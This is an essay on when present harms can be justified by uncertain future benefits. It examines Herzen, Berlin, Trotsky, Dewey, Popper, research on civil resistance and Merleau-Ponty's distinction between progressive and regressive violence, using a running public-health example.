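# Justifying Present Harm by Future Benefit When the Outcome Is Uncertain

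## The argument from future benefit and how it becomes arbitrary

People who harm others often offer a forward-looking justification, which defends the harm by pointing to a benefit they expect later. Governments do this when they flood a valley for a dam, revolutionaries when they shoot their opponents, and doctors when they prescribe a drug that will make a patient ill before it makes him well. A judge who punishes a thief instead appeals to a past theft, which anyone can investigate. A forward-looking justification depends on something that may never happen, and the person who offers it usually wants to act before anyone can find out whether it will.

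Almost everyone accepts some defences of present harm that appeal to future benefit and rejects others. It is hard to say what separates a defence worth considering from one that would excuse anything.

### The five premises

In full, the argument runs:

1. This act harms these people.
2. The act will bring this benefit.
3. The benefit would not come otherwise.
4. The benefit outweighs the harm.
5. It is permissible to impose the harm on the people who suffer it.

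The defender concludes that the act is right. In practice, defenders don't state most of the premises. A minister who calls a reform painful but worth it states the first and fourth premises and leaves her listeners to supply the rest.

Harm here means a loss to someone's life, body, liberty or livelihood, compared with what would have happened to that person without the act. It is still a harm even if the same person later gains more than he lost. Otherwise a surgeon would have no harm to justify when an operation succeeds.

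The counterfactual is what would have happened without the harmful act. Nobody ever observes it, so a defender can easily assume the third premise but will struggle to prove it. Suppose a city tears down a crowded quarter to stop cholera, and cholera declines. If it declined just as fast in cities that tore down nothing, the residents lost their homes for a benefit that would have come anyway. They have a similar grievance if the city could have achieved the same result by piping in clean water.

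Different premises need different tests. Whether the act harms anyone, and how badly, is a question about the present, so the most direct tests are those that examine the act itself before its results are known. The claims that the act will bring the benefit and that the benefit would not come otherwise are causal, and testing them requires tracing how the harm is supposed to produce the good. For political violence, the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty added a test of direction. He separated progressive violence, which its defenders say leads towards a society with less violence, from regressive violence, which preserves or deepens domination. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm can be judged by expected value (the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability) where someone can defend a probability, and by other rules where nobody can. Another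 question is who may have to bear the harm. A careful defender then writes down the whole argument so that others can challenge it, as engineers do in a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

A strict utilitarian, who judges acts only by their consequences for everyone's welfare, thinks the argument doesn't need the fifth premise, because imposing a harm is permissible whenever the benefit outweighs it and no better act is available. Many other moral philosophers disagree because they accept constraints, which are moral rules against certain kinds of act that hold even when breaking them would do more good. The standard example is a surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing a healthy visitor and sharing out his organs. Almost everyone thinks the surgeon may not do this, even though more people would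 live. Philosophers who accept constraints disagree about whether an enormous benefit could ever override one. Either way, a defender who has proved the first four premises must still argue for the fifth.

The verdict can also depend on when one gives it. Judging an act ex ante means going by what people could know beforehand, while judging it ex post means going by what happened afterwards. A surgeon who chooses the right operation but loses the patient acted well ex ante. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone acted badly ex ante, even though ex post he has injured nobody. Since people have to decide before they know the results, a justification for acting must hold ex ante. The results are still evidence of how good the forecasts were, and they are the best guide to whether to stop a policy that is still running.

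### Three ways of being arbitrary

In this report, a justification by future benefit is arbitrary if it would equally justify the opposite act, if no observation could refute it, or if the party it favours chooses the measure of success or the date of judgement. The ordinary sense of "arbitrary", meaning based on a whim, is too loose here because people who sacrifice others to the future seldom act on a whim, and many of them have an elaborate theory.

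Suppose a general wants to shell a besieged town because, he says, it will shorten the war and save lives. His deputy wants to lift the siege for the same reason. If neither has anything to add, that reason would justify sparing the town as well as it would justify shelling it, so it supports neither course. The general needs a fact that favours one course over the other, for instance that the garrison is about to surrender or that a relieving army is two days away.

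A justification is weaker than it looks if no observation could count against it. Suppose a party seizes farms and promises abundant harvests. If the harvest is good, the party credits the seizures, and if it is bad, the party blames saboteurs and seizes more farms. Since no harvest could count against the policy, none can count in its favour. Only the factual premises, those about harm, benefit and cause, need to be open to refutation by observation. The claim that the party may impose a loss on a particular farmer is a moral one, so measurement shouldn't be expected to refute it, and the party owes the farmer a moral argument for it.

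The remaining fault, common in respectable institutions, is choosing the measure of success and the date for judging it after seeing the results. For example, a dam authority floods a valley and promises the displaced farmers higher incomes within ten years. In the tenth year their incomes are down, so the authority publishes figures for electricity instead and explains that irrigation takes twenty years to mature. Both statements may be true, but with other results the authority could have picked a different measure and date. Officials make the same move when they justify a decision by its outcome (ex post) if it went well and by their intentions (ex ante) if it went badly.

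A defence can be free of all three faults and still be wrong. A slave-owner who announced how much cotton his plantation would yield by a certain year, and met that target exactly, would still have had no right to enslave people.

### The certain sacrifice and the uncertain benefit

The best-known complaint against sacrificing the present to the future came from Alexander Herzen (1812–1870), a Russian writer and revolutionary who left his country in 1847 and saw in Paris how the revolution of 1848 ended. The French had overthrown their king in February, and in June the new assembly put down a rising of the Paris poor. In the introduction to their Portuguese translation of Herzen's *From the Other Shore* (*Da Outra Margem*, 2020), Emir Maluf and Mona Lisa de Moraes de Freitas report that 1,500 insurgents died in four days, 12,000 people were imprisoned and 4,000 were exiled to Algeria. Herzen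 wrote the book in response to that defeat. It came out in German in 1850 and in Russian in 1855 and 1858, with a dedication in which he told his son not to look for solutions in it.

Isaiah Berlin, the Oxford philosopher and historian of ideas, set out the book's argument in an essay in The New York Review of Books in April 1979. Herzen attacked the doctrine, preached by almost every left-wing orator of his day, that people have a duty to sacrifice themselves or others to an abstraction such as Progress, Equality or Nationality. Its believers justified the slaughter of thousands today by the happiness of millions later. Herzen replied that the suffering is already real but the happiness may never come, and that nobody can predict the future well enough to promise it will. Berlin paraphrases him as saying that anyone who excuses present brutality with such a promise is either mad or a fraud.

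Berlin returned to Herzen in *On the Pursuit of the Ideal*, an address that The New York Review of Books printed in March 1988. He quotes the passage in which Herzen likens progress to Moloch, the god of human sacrifice, who draws back as the toilers approach and can only tell them that all will be beautiful after their death. An infinitely remote end, Herzen writes, "is not an end, but, if you like, a trap". A proper end must be nearer, at the very least the labourer's wage or pleasure in the work. Much of the book is dialogue between a sceptical middle-aged man and a romantic young one, and Togawa's study of it, *ゲルツェンの『向う岸から』について*, warns against simply taking the sceptic for Herzen. Berlin treats the complaint as Herzen's own, but it is equally strong whether or not Herzen held it.

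Herzen's point is that only the sacrifice is certain, and Berlin adds an argument about the size of the promised benefit. Someone who believes in a final solution to the problems of society, one that would make mankind happy for ever, will accept any sacrifice to achieve it. An unlimited benefit outweighs every harm, so the fourth premise no longer excludes anything, and the same promise can justify whatever the believer decides to do. Berlin attributes this faith to Lenin, Trotsky and Mao. He also thinks that the benefit they had in mind is impossible. Liberty conflicts with equality and strict justice with mercy, so the idea of a society that has all of them in full is incoherent, and waiting longer will not help. Even successful reforms create new needs and problems that nobody can foresee. A leader who is sure that he alone knows how to reach the final solution also has a reason to ignore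 everyone else, since he can attribute any objection to ignorance or malice, and he will not accept any observation as evidence against his case.

Uncertainty alone can't be a sufficient objection, because every future benefit is uncertain and it can be sensible to accept a certain loss for a merely possible benefit, as people do when they buy insurance. Distance isn't decisive either, since a forester who plants oaks for people not yet born may have better grounds for his forecast than a finance minister has for next year's. Distance tends to matter because forecasts usually get worse as they reach further ahead, and because the people who made the promise will be gone by the time it should be kept. Herzen and Berlin are most convincing when they argue against benefits with no limit and no date, because someone defending such benefits can never lose the argument and can always ask for more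 sacrifice.

### Why a flat ban fails

Neither Herzen nor Berlin would forbid all such arguments as too dangerous. On Berlin's account, Herzen was ready for violent change where actual misery and injustice called for it, but never for the sake of an abstract principle. Berlin allows that sacrifices for short-term goals may be right if people's plight is desperate enough, and that even revolutions, wars and assassinations may sometimes be necessary. He adds that such acts seldom have the consequences people anticipate, and that people who feel certain of the outcome invariably cause avoidable suffering.

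A ban on justifying present harm by uncertain future benefit would forbid surgery. The surgeon who opens a chest injures the patient today for the sake of years that may not follow. Few people object, because the patient has agreed, he is the one who stands to gain, and the records of earlier operations give both of them some idea of the odds. Quarantine is harder to defend. A health officer who confines a shipload of travellers for two weeks takes away the liberty of people who may not be infected, largely for the benefit of others and often against their will. Yet if the disease is deadly and spreads easily, most people would think her negligent for letting them go. She can also tell the travellers what day their confinement will end.

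Armed resistance to a tyranny is the hardest of these cases. Resisters kill conscripts and sometimes bystanders, the regime takes revenge on their families, and the uprising may fail. Berlin asks whether a man should resist a monstrous tyranny even if his parents or children would die as a result, and he offers no general rule. But a rule against ever resisting would restrain only the people willing to follow it, not the tyrant.

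Supporters of a ban also overlook the consequences of holding back. If the health officer ends the confinement because it is a present harm and the epidemic is only a forecast, some people will catch a disease they would otherwise have escaped. She might reply that doing harm is worse than letting it happen, and pacifists say something similar about violence. That position is respectable, but it rules out only one kind of act and needs its own defence. A pacifist can still accept surgery for its later benefit, so the position gives no reason to distrust every appeal to future benefit.

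### A running example

We can try out each of the tests on an invented case. A government is considering an unspecified public programme. Its planners expect the programme to cause 100 deaths in its first five years, and they promise that it will prevent 1,000 over the next twenty.

Comparing the two figures is not enough. The first is a forecast for the next few years by people who would gladly report a smaller number, while the second is a promise about a much longer period by people who want the programme to go ahead. These deaths might also fall over those twenty years for other reasons, such as better medicine or a milder programme that nobody proposed. Those who die early may live in different towns from those the programme saves later, or belong to an older generation, and perhaps nobody asked for their consent.

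Suppose an auditor examines the programme at the end of its fifth year. She finds about 100 deaths in the register and no prevented deaths, since none was due yet. The register would look the same whether or not the programme was going to deliver the promised benefit. Unless the planners said at the outset what results they expected by the eighth or tenth year, and what result would make them stop, she has no basis for telling them they were wrong.

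## Does the harm produce the benefit?

When the decision is made, nobody can check whether a harmful act will bring the promised benefit or whether the benefit would have come anyway. But someone defending the act can state his causal claims in a way that lets other people check them later. If he won't, they have little reason to believe him.

### What a claimant must put in writing

Before the harm begins, the defender should write down how he expects the act to produce the benefit, when the benefit will appear and how he will measure it. He should also name the alternatives he rejected and the result that would make him stop.

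Suppose the invented programme, which is expected to cause 100 deaths and save 1,000 lives, works by closing small rural hospitals to pay for a few large ones. Some patients will die on the longer journey, but surgeons in the large hospitals will operate more often, get better at it and lose fewer patients. Knowing this mechanism, an auditor can check the steps between the closures and the lives saved. By the third year she can count how many operations each surgeon performs, and by the fifth she can see whether their patients have fewer complications. If the surgeons operate no more often than before, the programme can't save lives in this way, and she can find that out without waiting twenty years.

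The planners must also choose a measure that would show the benefit. Preventing 1,000 deaths over twenty years means preventing an average of 50 a year. Suppose about 400 people a year in the region die after surgery. If the deaths are independent of one another, chance alone moves that count by around 20 from year to year (the square root of 400), so a fall of 50 would soon be noticeable. But if the planners instead use deaths from all causes, of which there are 10,000 a year, chance moves the count by about 100, and a fall of 50 would be hard to detect. Even with a perfect forecast of how many people would have died otherwise, the accumulated fall would take sixteen years to reach twice the size of the chance variation, so this measure could not refute the planners' claim for most of the programme.

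Some measures of success reward the wrong thing. The philosopher J. McKenzie Alexander recounts in *We can work it out* (2024) that Soviet planners judged factories' success by how much raw material they used. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained that sofas were getting bigger and chandeliers had become heavy enough to pull loose from the ceiling.

A harm adds less benefit if a rejected, less harmful alternative would have achieved much of the same good. Perhaps the government could keep the rural hospitals open for emergencies and move only planned surgery to the large ones. If that plan would prevent 900 deaths and cause none, closing the hospitals would prevent only 100 more deaths while causing 100.

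The planners should also say what would make them reopen the hospitals, for instance no fall in surgical deaths by the eighth year. Only the harm and benefit still to come can count for or against continuing, since the patients who died on the road are dead either way. But people who have already caused harm are tempted to carry on so that it won't have been for nothing.

### Trotsky and Dewey on means and ends

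In 1938 Leon Trotsky and the American philosopher John Dewey argued in print about whether Marxists had examined the consequences of their methods. Trotsky, a leader of the Russian revolution, was living in Mexico after Stalin had driven him into exile. Prosecutors at Stalin's show trials in Moscow had accused him of plotting against the Soviet state, but an international commission led by Dewey cleared him after holding hearings in Coyoacán in April 1937. Many critics still thought that he and Stalin shared the principle that the end justifies the means, and that this principle explained the purges.

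Trotsky, in *Their Morals and Ours* (1938), agreed that only an end can justify a means, but added that the end needs a justification too. He wrote that, for a Marxist, an end is justified if it leads to greater human power over nature and abolishes the power of some people over others. He answered the objection that this permits anything by saying that it permits only what "really leads to the liberation of mankind." He thought this ruled out setting one group of workers against another, trying to make the masses happy without their taking part, and teaching them to worship leaders. He also argued that staging false trials and passing off defeats as victories, as the Stalinists did, could only prolong the rule of a clique.

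In *Means and Ends* (1938), Dewey too rejected eternal moral truths and held that only consequences can justify a means. He distinguished two things that people call the end. One is the outcome that the means actually bring about. The other, the end-in-view, is the idea of an outcome that guides people while they act, as the idea of a finished house guides a builder. Dewey thought "the end justifies the means" has a bad name because people justify their means by the end-in-view. They sincerely aim at liberation, so they don't look at what their methods are bringing about.

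Trotsky's standard should have led him to compare every means that might bring liberation, without deciding beforehand which was best. Instead, he says that revolutionary morality deduces its rules of conduct from the laws of social development, and above all from the class struggle, "this law of all laws". Dewey objects that this skips the comparison. It is as if a doctor thought he could deduce the only way to health from a law of biology, and so could stop studying biology.

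The objection holds even if history does move by class struggle, because that law doesn't guarantee that the struggle will produce liberation. Class struggle can also take many forms, such as strikes, election campaigns and armed risings, and a revolutionary could only know which to choose by comparing their results. Dewey doesn't rule out class struggle as a means. New Politics' *Revisiting Their Morals and Ours* points out that his main complaint was that Trotsky chose it a priori, not that Trotsky judged means by their ends.

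Trotsky argues least for the premise that the benefit would not come without the harm. He states in a subordinate clause that liberation "can be achieved only through revolution" and gives no argument for it there.

### Can a defender of Trotsky answer?

Trotsky wanted to write a reply but, according to Novack (1965), other work prevented him. A defender can find part of an answer in the original essay, where Trotsky discusses individual terror, the assassination of officials by lone revolutionaries. He sympathises with people who kill their oppressors but rejects the method because "both theory and experience" show, he says, that an assassin can't take the place of a mass movement and so can't reach the goal. Whether a method can reach its goal is at least the kind of question Dewey wanted him to ask. Trotsky also denies that his criteria give automatic answers and says that the experience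 of the movement, interpreted by theory, must decide particular cases.

The defender could add that everyone has to rely on theory. A doctor facing a new disease has no records of it and must reason from what she knows about similar ones. Revolutions are rare and differ greatly, so a revolutionary who waited for a good sample would never act. That is a fair reply to someone who wants a controlled trial of revolution, but Dewey asks only that revolutionaries check whether their actions are having the effects they predicted, as the doctor checks whether her patient is improving.

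Trotsky didn't do this consistently. In a sequel, *Moralists and Sycophants Against Marxism* (1939), he defends taking and shooting enemy hostages, mainly against Victor Serge, who had translated the first essay and severely criticised it. Trotsky replies that armies have taken hostages in all civil wars, so anyone who condemns the practice must also condemn civil war. He adds that soldiers kill conscripts who never chose to fight and that shells hit children, whereas hostage-takers can at least select people with ties to the enemy. These arguments may show that his critics are inconsistent, but they don't show that shooting hostages ever brought liberation closer. He says both sides took hostages in Spain, so the practice could not have secured victory for both.

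He concedes that secret trials greatly increase the possibility of mistakes, and asks what else follows from that. Someone applying Dewey's test would want to know how many innocent people the secret courts condemned, and whether workers came to fear their own government as a result.

Trotsky also treats good and bad results differently. The German socialist Karl Liebknecht opposed the First World War when hardly anyone else did, and Trotsky says that later events wholly confirmed Liebknecht's politics. Yet in the earlier essay he calls the destruction of the Bolshevik party an episode in world reaction and says it does not reduce the party's historic significance. If he treats successes as confirming the theory and failures as only episodes, no result could count against it.

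A defender could repair the position by treating class struggle as a hypothesis and stating in advance which results would count against it. This would give her the kind of argument Dewey asked for, but she would have to give up the claim that a law of history settles the matter. The philosopher Herbert Marcuse later moved partly toward such an argument with his "historical calculus", which compares the harm done by a revolution with the harm done by the existing order.

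### Popper's case for small changes

The philosopher Karl Popper distrusted laws of history as much as Dewey did, and also objected to the scale of the plans people based on them. In his 1940 lecture *Ideal and Reality in Society*, whose argument reappears in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he contrasts two kinds of social engineer. The utopian engineer draws up a blueprint for a whole society and works towards it. The piecemeal engineer looks for the worst existing evils and changes one institution at a time, such as a health insurance scheme or an arbitration court, correcting it when it goes wrong.

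Much of Popper's argument is that planners who rebuild a whole society cannot easily learn whether their measures work. A government that changes a single tax has some chance of seeing what the tax did, but if it changes taxes, land ownership, schools and courts at once, nobody can tell which change caused what. Complaints would help, but rebuilding a society provokes so many that the planners have to ignore or silence them, including the reasonable ones. Powerful people come to depend on the plan's success, and those who have sacrificed for it find it hard to call it a mistake. When the ideal is very distant, it is also hard to tell whether a given step led towards or away from it, particularly if the planners expect to follow a zigzag path.

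In *Utopia and Violence*, an address he gave in Brussels in 1947, Popper adds that the goal may change. Reconstruction takes a long time and people's ideals change meanwhile, so sacrifices made for the old ideal may turn out to have led away from the new one. The planners can prevent this only by suppressing anyone who proposes a different ideal. He advises fighting "concrete evils" instead, for example by guaranteeing a minimum income to fight poverty or building hospitals to fight disease. People who suffer from these evils can describe them, and people who disagree about the ideal society can still agree that they are evils. Like Herzen, he refuses to sacrifice one generation to the happiness of later ones. He points out that the same principle would justify sacrificing each future period to the one after it.

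This advice doesn't settle the hospital programme, which attacks a concrete evil and still kills 100 people first. A modest plan aimed at a known misery can fail too. It also isn't always clear which plans count as piecemeal. William Gorton reports in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Popper that when Popper wrote *The Open Society*, he regarded at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal. But to Gorton, Soviet planning seems to have all the elements of utopian engineering. He notes that collectivising farms led to a steep fall in output and some 10 million deaths.

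Some problems are also hard to reform one piece at a time. A country that drives on the left can't move its traffic to the right street by street. Alexander argues that Popper offers a false choice between repairing single institutions and rebuilding everything, and so overlooks sets of problems in which solving one affects the others. He borrows a picture from evolutionary biology, in which every combination of policies is a point on a map and the height of the ground shows how well society does there. A piecemeal reformer always steps uphill, so she stops at the top of the nearest hill. There may be a mountain across the valley, but to reach it she would first have to go down, making society worse off. Alexander's examples are Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal and the reforms of Clement Attlee's government in Britain after the Second World War, both of which changed many institutions together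 without planning every detail.

In the valley metaphor, walking downhill is a present harm that might be necessary for a later benefit. But the reformer can't tell from the slope at her feet whether it leads to a mountain or a swamp. Alexander thinks nobody could know enough to plan a whole society, and he takes the Soviet failure as evidence. Roosevelt and Attlee, by contrast, had enthusiastic public support and faced elections, and people could judge a pension scheme or a health service without waiting for the rest of the plan. A large change is easier to defend if its parts produce results early on. The more a plan depends on everything being finished, the longer the people it harms have to trust the planners without seeing results.

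### The record of violent and nonviolent campaigns

Revolutionaries often say that only violence can bring down a violent regime. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, presents evidence on this causal claim from 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. Of the campaigns classified as primarily nonviolent, 53 per cent succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the primarily violent ones.

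Chenoweth and Stephan counted a campaign as a success if it achieved its full stated goal within a year of its peak and had a discernible effect on the outcome. Using one rule for every case kept them from extending the deadline for movements they admired. Under this rule, however, a movement that helped bring about a change ten years later counts as a failure, and the Iranian revolution of 1979 counts as a nonviolent success because the Shah fell, regardless of what the new rulers did to their opponents afterwards.

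Chenoweth and Stephan proposed that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often because they attract more people. The average nonviolent campaign had about 200,000 participants, compared with about 50,000 for the average violent one, because people who would never join a guerrilla band can join a boycott. A large crowd is also more likely to include the soldiers' relatives and neighbours, so the soldiers may refuse to shoot.

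Chenoweth and Stephan's comparison of violent and nonviolent campaigns depends on how they chose the cases. They drew the violent campaigns largely from databases of wars, which leave out conflicts with few battle deaths. They drew the nonviolent ones from the scholarly literature, then asked specialists to check the list. A protest that the police crush in a week may never reach that literature, and if many such failures are missing, the 53 per cent success rate for nonviolent campaigns is too high. But small armed bands that an army wipes out early are also missing, so it is hard to say which success rate is more overstated. Movements don't choose their methods at random either. Perhaps people take up arms mainly where the regime is so brutal that they would have lost by any method. Chenoweth and Stephan allowed for differences between regimes and still found an advantage for nonviolence,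 but they could adjust only for differences that someone had recorded.

Other critics dispute how the campaigns were coded. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley, in *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (2018), argued that a division into violent and nonviolent hides the rioting, stone-throwing and arson in many uprisings without guns. In Egypt in 2011, for example, crowds burned police stations within days of the first protests. Kadivar and Ketchley found that riots tended to accompany political liberalisation in 103 non-democracies between 1990 and 2004. Alexei Anisin, in *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance* (2020), argued that the original list also left out relevant campaigns, and that the case for strict nonviolence is weaker once researchers count unarmed violence separately. These criticisms give less support to armed struggle, because riots are not armed campaigns.

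The success rates of both methods have since fallen. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent revolutions had succeeded since 2010, and only 8 per cent of violent ones. Nonviolent revolutions had gone from being about twice as likely to succeed as violent ones to about four times as likely. Chenoweth suggested that the newer nonviolent campaigns were smaller and relied too heavily on street demonstrations, and that governments had learned how to counter them. A forecast made in 2010 from the earlier averages would have been too optimistic about either method.

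A movement facing a regime that shoots every protester may have good reason to think that average success rates don't apply to it. Its leaders should then explain what makes their case different, what they expect to achieve with weapons, and by when. The failure of peaceful protest isn't by itself a reason to expect more from armed revolt, which has failed more often.

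## Progressive and regressive violence in Merleau-Ponty and Marcuse

Trotsky gave no argument for his premise that only revolution could bring liberation. In *Humanism and Terror* (1947), Merleau-Ponty asked whether the revolution Trotsky had helped to lead was still heading towards liberation. Many people in France at the time hoped that it was. French Communists had fought bravely in the Resistance, and the Soviet army had beaten Hitler in the east. *Merleau-Ponty's Critique of Marxist Scientism* (O'Neill, 1978) notes that people on the left could still hope that Europe need not become a satellite of either the United States or the Soviet Union.

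### Koestler's prisoner

Merleau-Ponty was answering *Darkness at Noon* (1940), a novel by Arthur Koestler, a Hungarian-born former member of the Communist Party. Its hero, Rubashov, is an old Bolshevik who has never treated his own feelings as a reason to act. He and his comrades mockingly call the word "I" the "grammatical fiction". He expels a loyal comrade who questions the party line, breaks a dockers' boycott because the Soviet Union might lose an export market, and does not defend Arlova, who loves him, when the party turns on her. Then the party arrests him too. In prison he taps messages through the wall to a tsarist officer, the kind of man he used to have shot, and starts to see the revolution as its victims see it. He still confesses to crimes he did not commit, because he has always believed that the party decides what is right.

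Koestler partly had in mind Nikolai Bukharin, a Bolshevik leader who had opposed forcing peasants into collective farms. A Moscow court sentenced Bukharin to death in March 1938. Merleau-Ponty thought Koestler left such a man only two positions: the commissar, who treats people as material for history and can excuse any killing, and the yogi, who cares only for the purity of his own soul and has to condemn every killing. Merleau-Ponty wanted to judge killings by the course of events they belonged to and still be able to condemn some of them.

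### From existing violence to progressive violence

Merleau-Ponty starts by arguing that the regimes that condemn communist violence are violent themselves. He writes that respect for the law had served to justify police strikebreaking in the United States, and that liberal principles still served to justify military repression in Indochina and Palestine. England's prosperity depended on exploiting its colonies. He considers the lynching of a black man in Louisiana as unforgivable as Rubashov's death. In his view, the world was already violent before communists used force, and people who refuse to fight an oppressive order leave its victims oppressed. In the English version that O'Neill quotes, the choice is not "between purity and violence but between different kinds of violence".

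The political theorist Barry Cooper objected that one can also choose to suffer violence rather than inflict it. Chiujdea (2013), in *Maurice Merleau-Ponty on Violence and Marxism*, replies that when a person refuses to fight, someone else often suffers for it. An Allied soldier who refused to harm a guard at Auschwitz would have left the prisoners to suffer.

That is a good reply to Cooper, but it shows only that anyone defending the existing order must count its victims too, not that all orders are equally violent. If they were, a reviewer of the English translation pointed out in The New York Review of Books of 3 September 1970, nobody could hope to change the world by replacing one with another.

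Merleau-Ponty adds that nobody has a science of the future. He compares people in history to a traveller whose own progress keeps altering the landscape, so that an obstacle becomes an opening and the shortest path turns out to be the longest. In settled times, a politician can administer laws that almost everyone accepts, and violence may be rare. When a society's foundations give way, as in France in 1940, people must choose before they can know the consequences, and each person's freedom mortally threatens someone else's.

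Merleau-Ponty nevertheless holds politicians responsible for the results. His example is a Frenchman who took no bribes and collaborated in 1940 because he sincerely thought a German victory was inevitable. For Merleau-Ponty, this man shares the blame for what collaboration led to, including the militia that hunted the Resistance and the execution of the philosopher Georges Politzer. He writes that a politician has no right to be mistaken. Cormick (2016) rejects this "objective" responsibility, arguing that people can't be guilty of an outcome that they couldn't have foreseen or that is the opposite of what they intended. This criticism is strong where the outcome really was unforeseeable, but a man who joins an occupying army's administration can foresee that it will shoot people, even if he can't foresee whom.

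Because Merleau-Ponty holds that violence already exists and that good intentions excuse nobody, he judges a kind of violence by where it tends to lead. It is progressive if it tends to abolish itself by creating a society in which people treat one another as human beings, and regressive if it tends to perpetuate itself. To apply this test, one must consider an act as part of its situation and regime. He says that lies, bloodshed and dictatorship are justified if, and only to the extent that, they make the power of the working class possible. Following Marx, he gives workers this role because they have lost their country, their work and their own lives to others, and so can recognise one another across every division and form a society without masters.

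O'Neill explains the argument with the Marxist image of a midwife. The midwife's intervention is painful, but the child already exists and will be born, and this is supposed to distinguish revolutionary violence from the violence of any tyrant who has a plan. O'Neill also sees a flaw in the image, because a newborn depends on adults for years, and a working class that depended on the party for that long would not be governing itself.

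### The signs of direction

A test of direction is useful only if people can judge the direction before the outcome is known. In his preface Merleau-Ponty gives four signs of progress towards the society he has in mind. People should increasingly recognise one another as human beings, the movement should become more international, the state should weaken, and the workers should hold effective power. He also limits the means a party may use. It may not systematically deceive the workers or hide its real aims from them for long, because that would make them less able to understand their own situation and take power. His model is Lenin's conduct in 1921, when the Bolsheviks allowed private trade again under the New Economic Policy. Lenin told the workers that this was a retreat and explained why.

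Merleau-Ponty then looks for these signs in the Soviet Union of 1947 and finds mostly the reverse. Differences of rank had grown considerably over ten years. Workers played an insignificant part in party congresses, and members may still have argued about policy in their local cells, but they never did so in public. He says that nobody was executed for a political disagreement in Lenin's time, but that the courts now treated disagreement as an ordinary crime. What Communists wrote was further and further from what they thought. He concludes that it would be hard to argue that the system was moving toward his four signs.

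Merleau-Ponty doesn't conclude that communism is going the wrong way, though what he reports suggests it. He says that one can be neither an anti-communist nor a communist, because the Marxist criticism of capitalism remains valid while the revolution has come to a halt. He wants to keep free discussion alive until another popular movement worth joining appears. Near the end of the book, in a passage that The Harvard Crimson quotes, he writes that it "still has to be known" whether Communist violence is progressive.

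Another passage makes the four signs harder to use. Chiujdea reports that Merleau-Ponty borrowed from Trotsky the comparison of revolutionary state power to a lamp that burns brightest just before it goes out. If the comparison holds, a dictatorship may become more violent shortly before it disappears. A defender who accepts both the signs and the comparison can count either a weakening or a strengthening state as progress. He would have to say how long the state may keep growing stronger before it disappears.

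### Bukharin in the dock

Merleau-Ponty asks why Bukharin, an intelligent man who denied being a spy or a saboteur, still admitted political guilt. He sets aside whether Bukharin really led an organised opposition and whether the country's defence required his death. He thinks Bukharin admitted guilt because he judged himself as a revolutionary must. Bukharin had opposed the forced collectivisation of farms, as had the kulaks, the richer peasants. With a war approaching, an honest opponent could become a rallying point for people who wanted the regime to fall. Bukharin came to see his opposition as a danger to the revolution, though he had never meant to harm it.

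The trial record shows how little this kind of guilt depended on evidence. In an exchange that O'Neill reprints, the prosecutor, Andrei Vyshinsky, asks Bukharin whether a colleague, in a talk with him, had linked a hostile act against the writer Maxim Gorky with overthrowing the Soviet government. "In essence he did," Bukharin answers. Asked what he had thought at the time, he says he hardly thought at all, since the talk lasted a few seconds, and that he can explain it only after the event. The court was deciding what those few seconds of conversation would have led to if the opposition had won. O'Neill says that words such as "terrorism" and "wrecking" got their meaning in this trial from the exchange itself, and that no outside fact could confirm or refute them.

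Merleau-Ponty's critics accused him of defending the trials and of thinking that the victory at Stalingrad in 1943 had proved the judges right. He replied that nobody in 1937 could have foreseen a chain of events from Bukharin's death to the victory. He also admitted that the counterfactual premise, that the victory required the death, can't be proved even afterwards. So the victory couldn't justify the trials at the time or later. He also blamed the regime for presenting its opponents as spies. If it believed it had to kill them to protect the revolution, he thought it should have said so.

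Merleau-Ponty admits that because the future is open, either those in power have no legitimate claim to use violence or their opponents have an equal one. This weakens any ruler's appeal to the future. Stalin could say that executing Bukharin would save socialism, and Bukharin could have said the same of removing Stalin. The justification is arbitrary in the first sense, because it supports the opposite act equally well. Only evidence about whether Soviet society was moving toward socialism could decide between their claims, and Merleau-Ponty's own evidence counted against Stalin.

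### Three objections from 1970

The reviewer in The New York Review of Books had lived through the Nazi occupation and found it far-fetched that the terror of the 1930s might have been necessary to defeat Hitler. In 1939 a former Soviet agent had written that Stalin was removing potential opponents so that he could ally with Germany, and in 1956 Khrushchev described the enormous damage the purges had done to the country's defences. But the reviewer was more concerned with three faults in the reasoning than with these facts.

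Merleau-Ponty had assumed that time would make the meaning of a political act clear. The reviewer compares this to buying shares. A buyer who has lost money after six months seems to have been wrong, but six months later she seems to have been right. Historians still disagree about Caesar's conquests, the Crusades and Ivan the Terrible. Merleau-Ponty himself thought it an open question whether Napoleon had destroyed or consolidated the French Revolution. If the verdict never becomes final, an executioner can always claim that it will later be in his favour.

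A defender can answer that she doesn't need a final verdict if she names a date and a measure beforehand. Historians may never agree on what the Crusades meant, but they can find out whether a government held fewer prisoners in its tenth year than in its fifth. This answer saves the test of direction, but the defender can no longer appeal to what happens after that date. If the government holds more prisoners in its tenth year, she has lost the argument, even if she expects the number to fall later.

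The reviewer next objects that no system of violence has ever abolished itself. A cruel government may provoke a revolt that ends it, but the government deserves no credit for that. One possible counterexample is the Allied occupation of western Germany. The Allies conquered the country with enormous violence and ruled it by decree, then let its people elect a parliament in 1949 and ended the occupation in 1955. They ruled by force and still gave up power, which suggests when other such rulers might do so. The occupiers had a limited task, their own voters wanted the troops home, and they could leave without fearing their successors. A party that means to remake society has an unlimited task, and its leaders have strong reason to fear what would happen to them if they stepped down.

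West Germany still had police and prisons, so even this example shows only that violence can lead to a society with much less violence, which is less than Merleau-Ponty needs. If he accepts that weaker goal, he has some historical support, but he must then say how much less violence he expects and compare it with the violence used. Chiujdea similarly argues that because Merleau-Ponty doesn't think politics will ever be free of violence, his distinction between progressive and regressive violence comes down to weighing the present against a better future, and people can adjust that calculation to justify almost any violence. Chiujdea adds that no such calculation could justify killing people today for the sake of future generations. This objection would hold even if the forecast were perfect.

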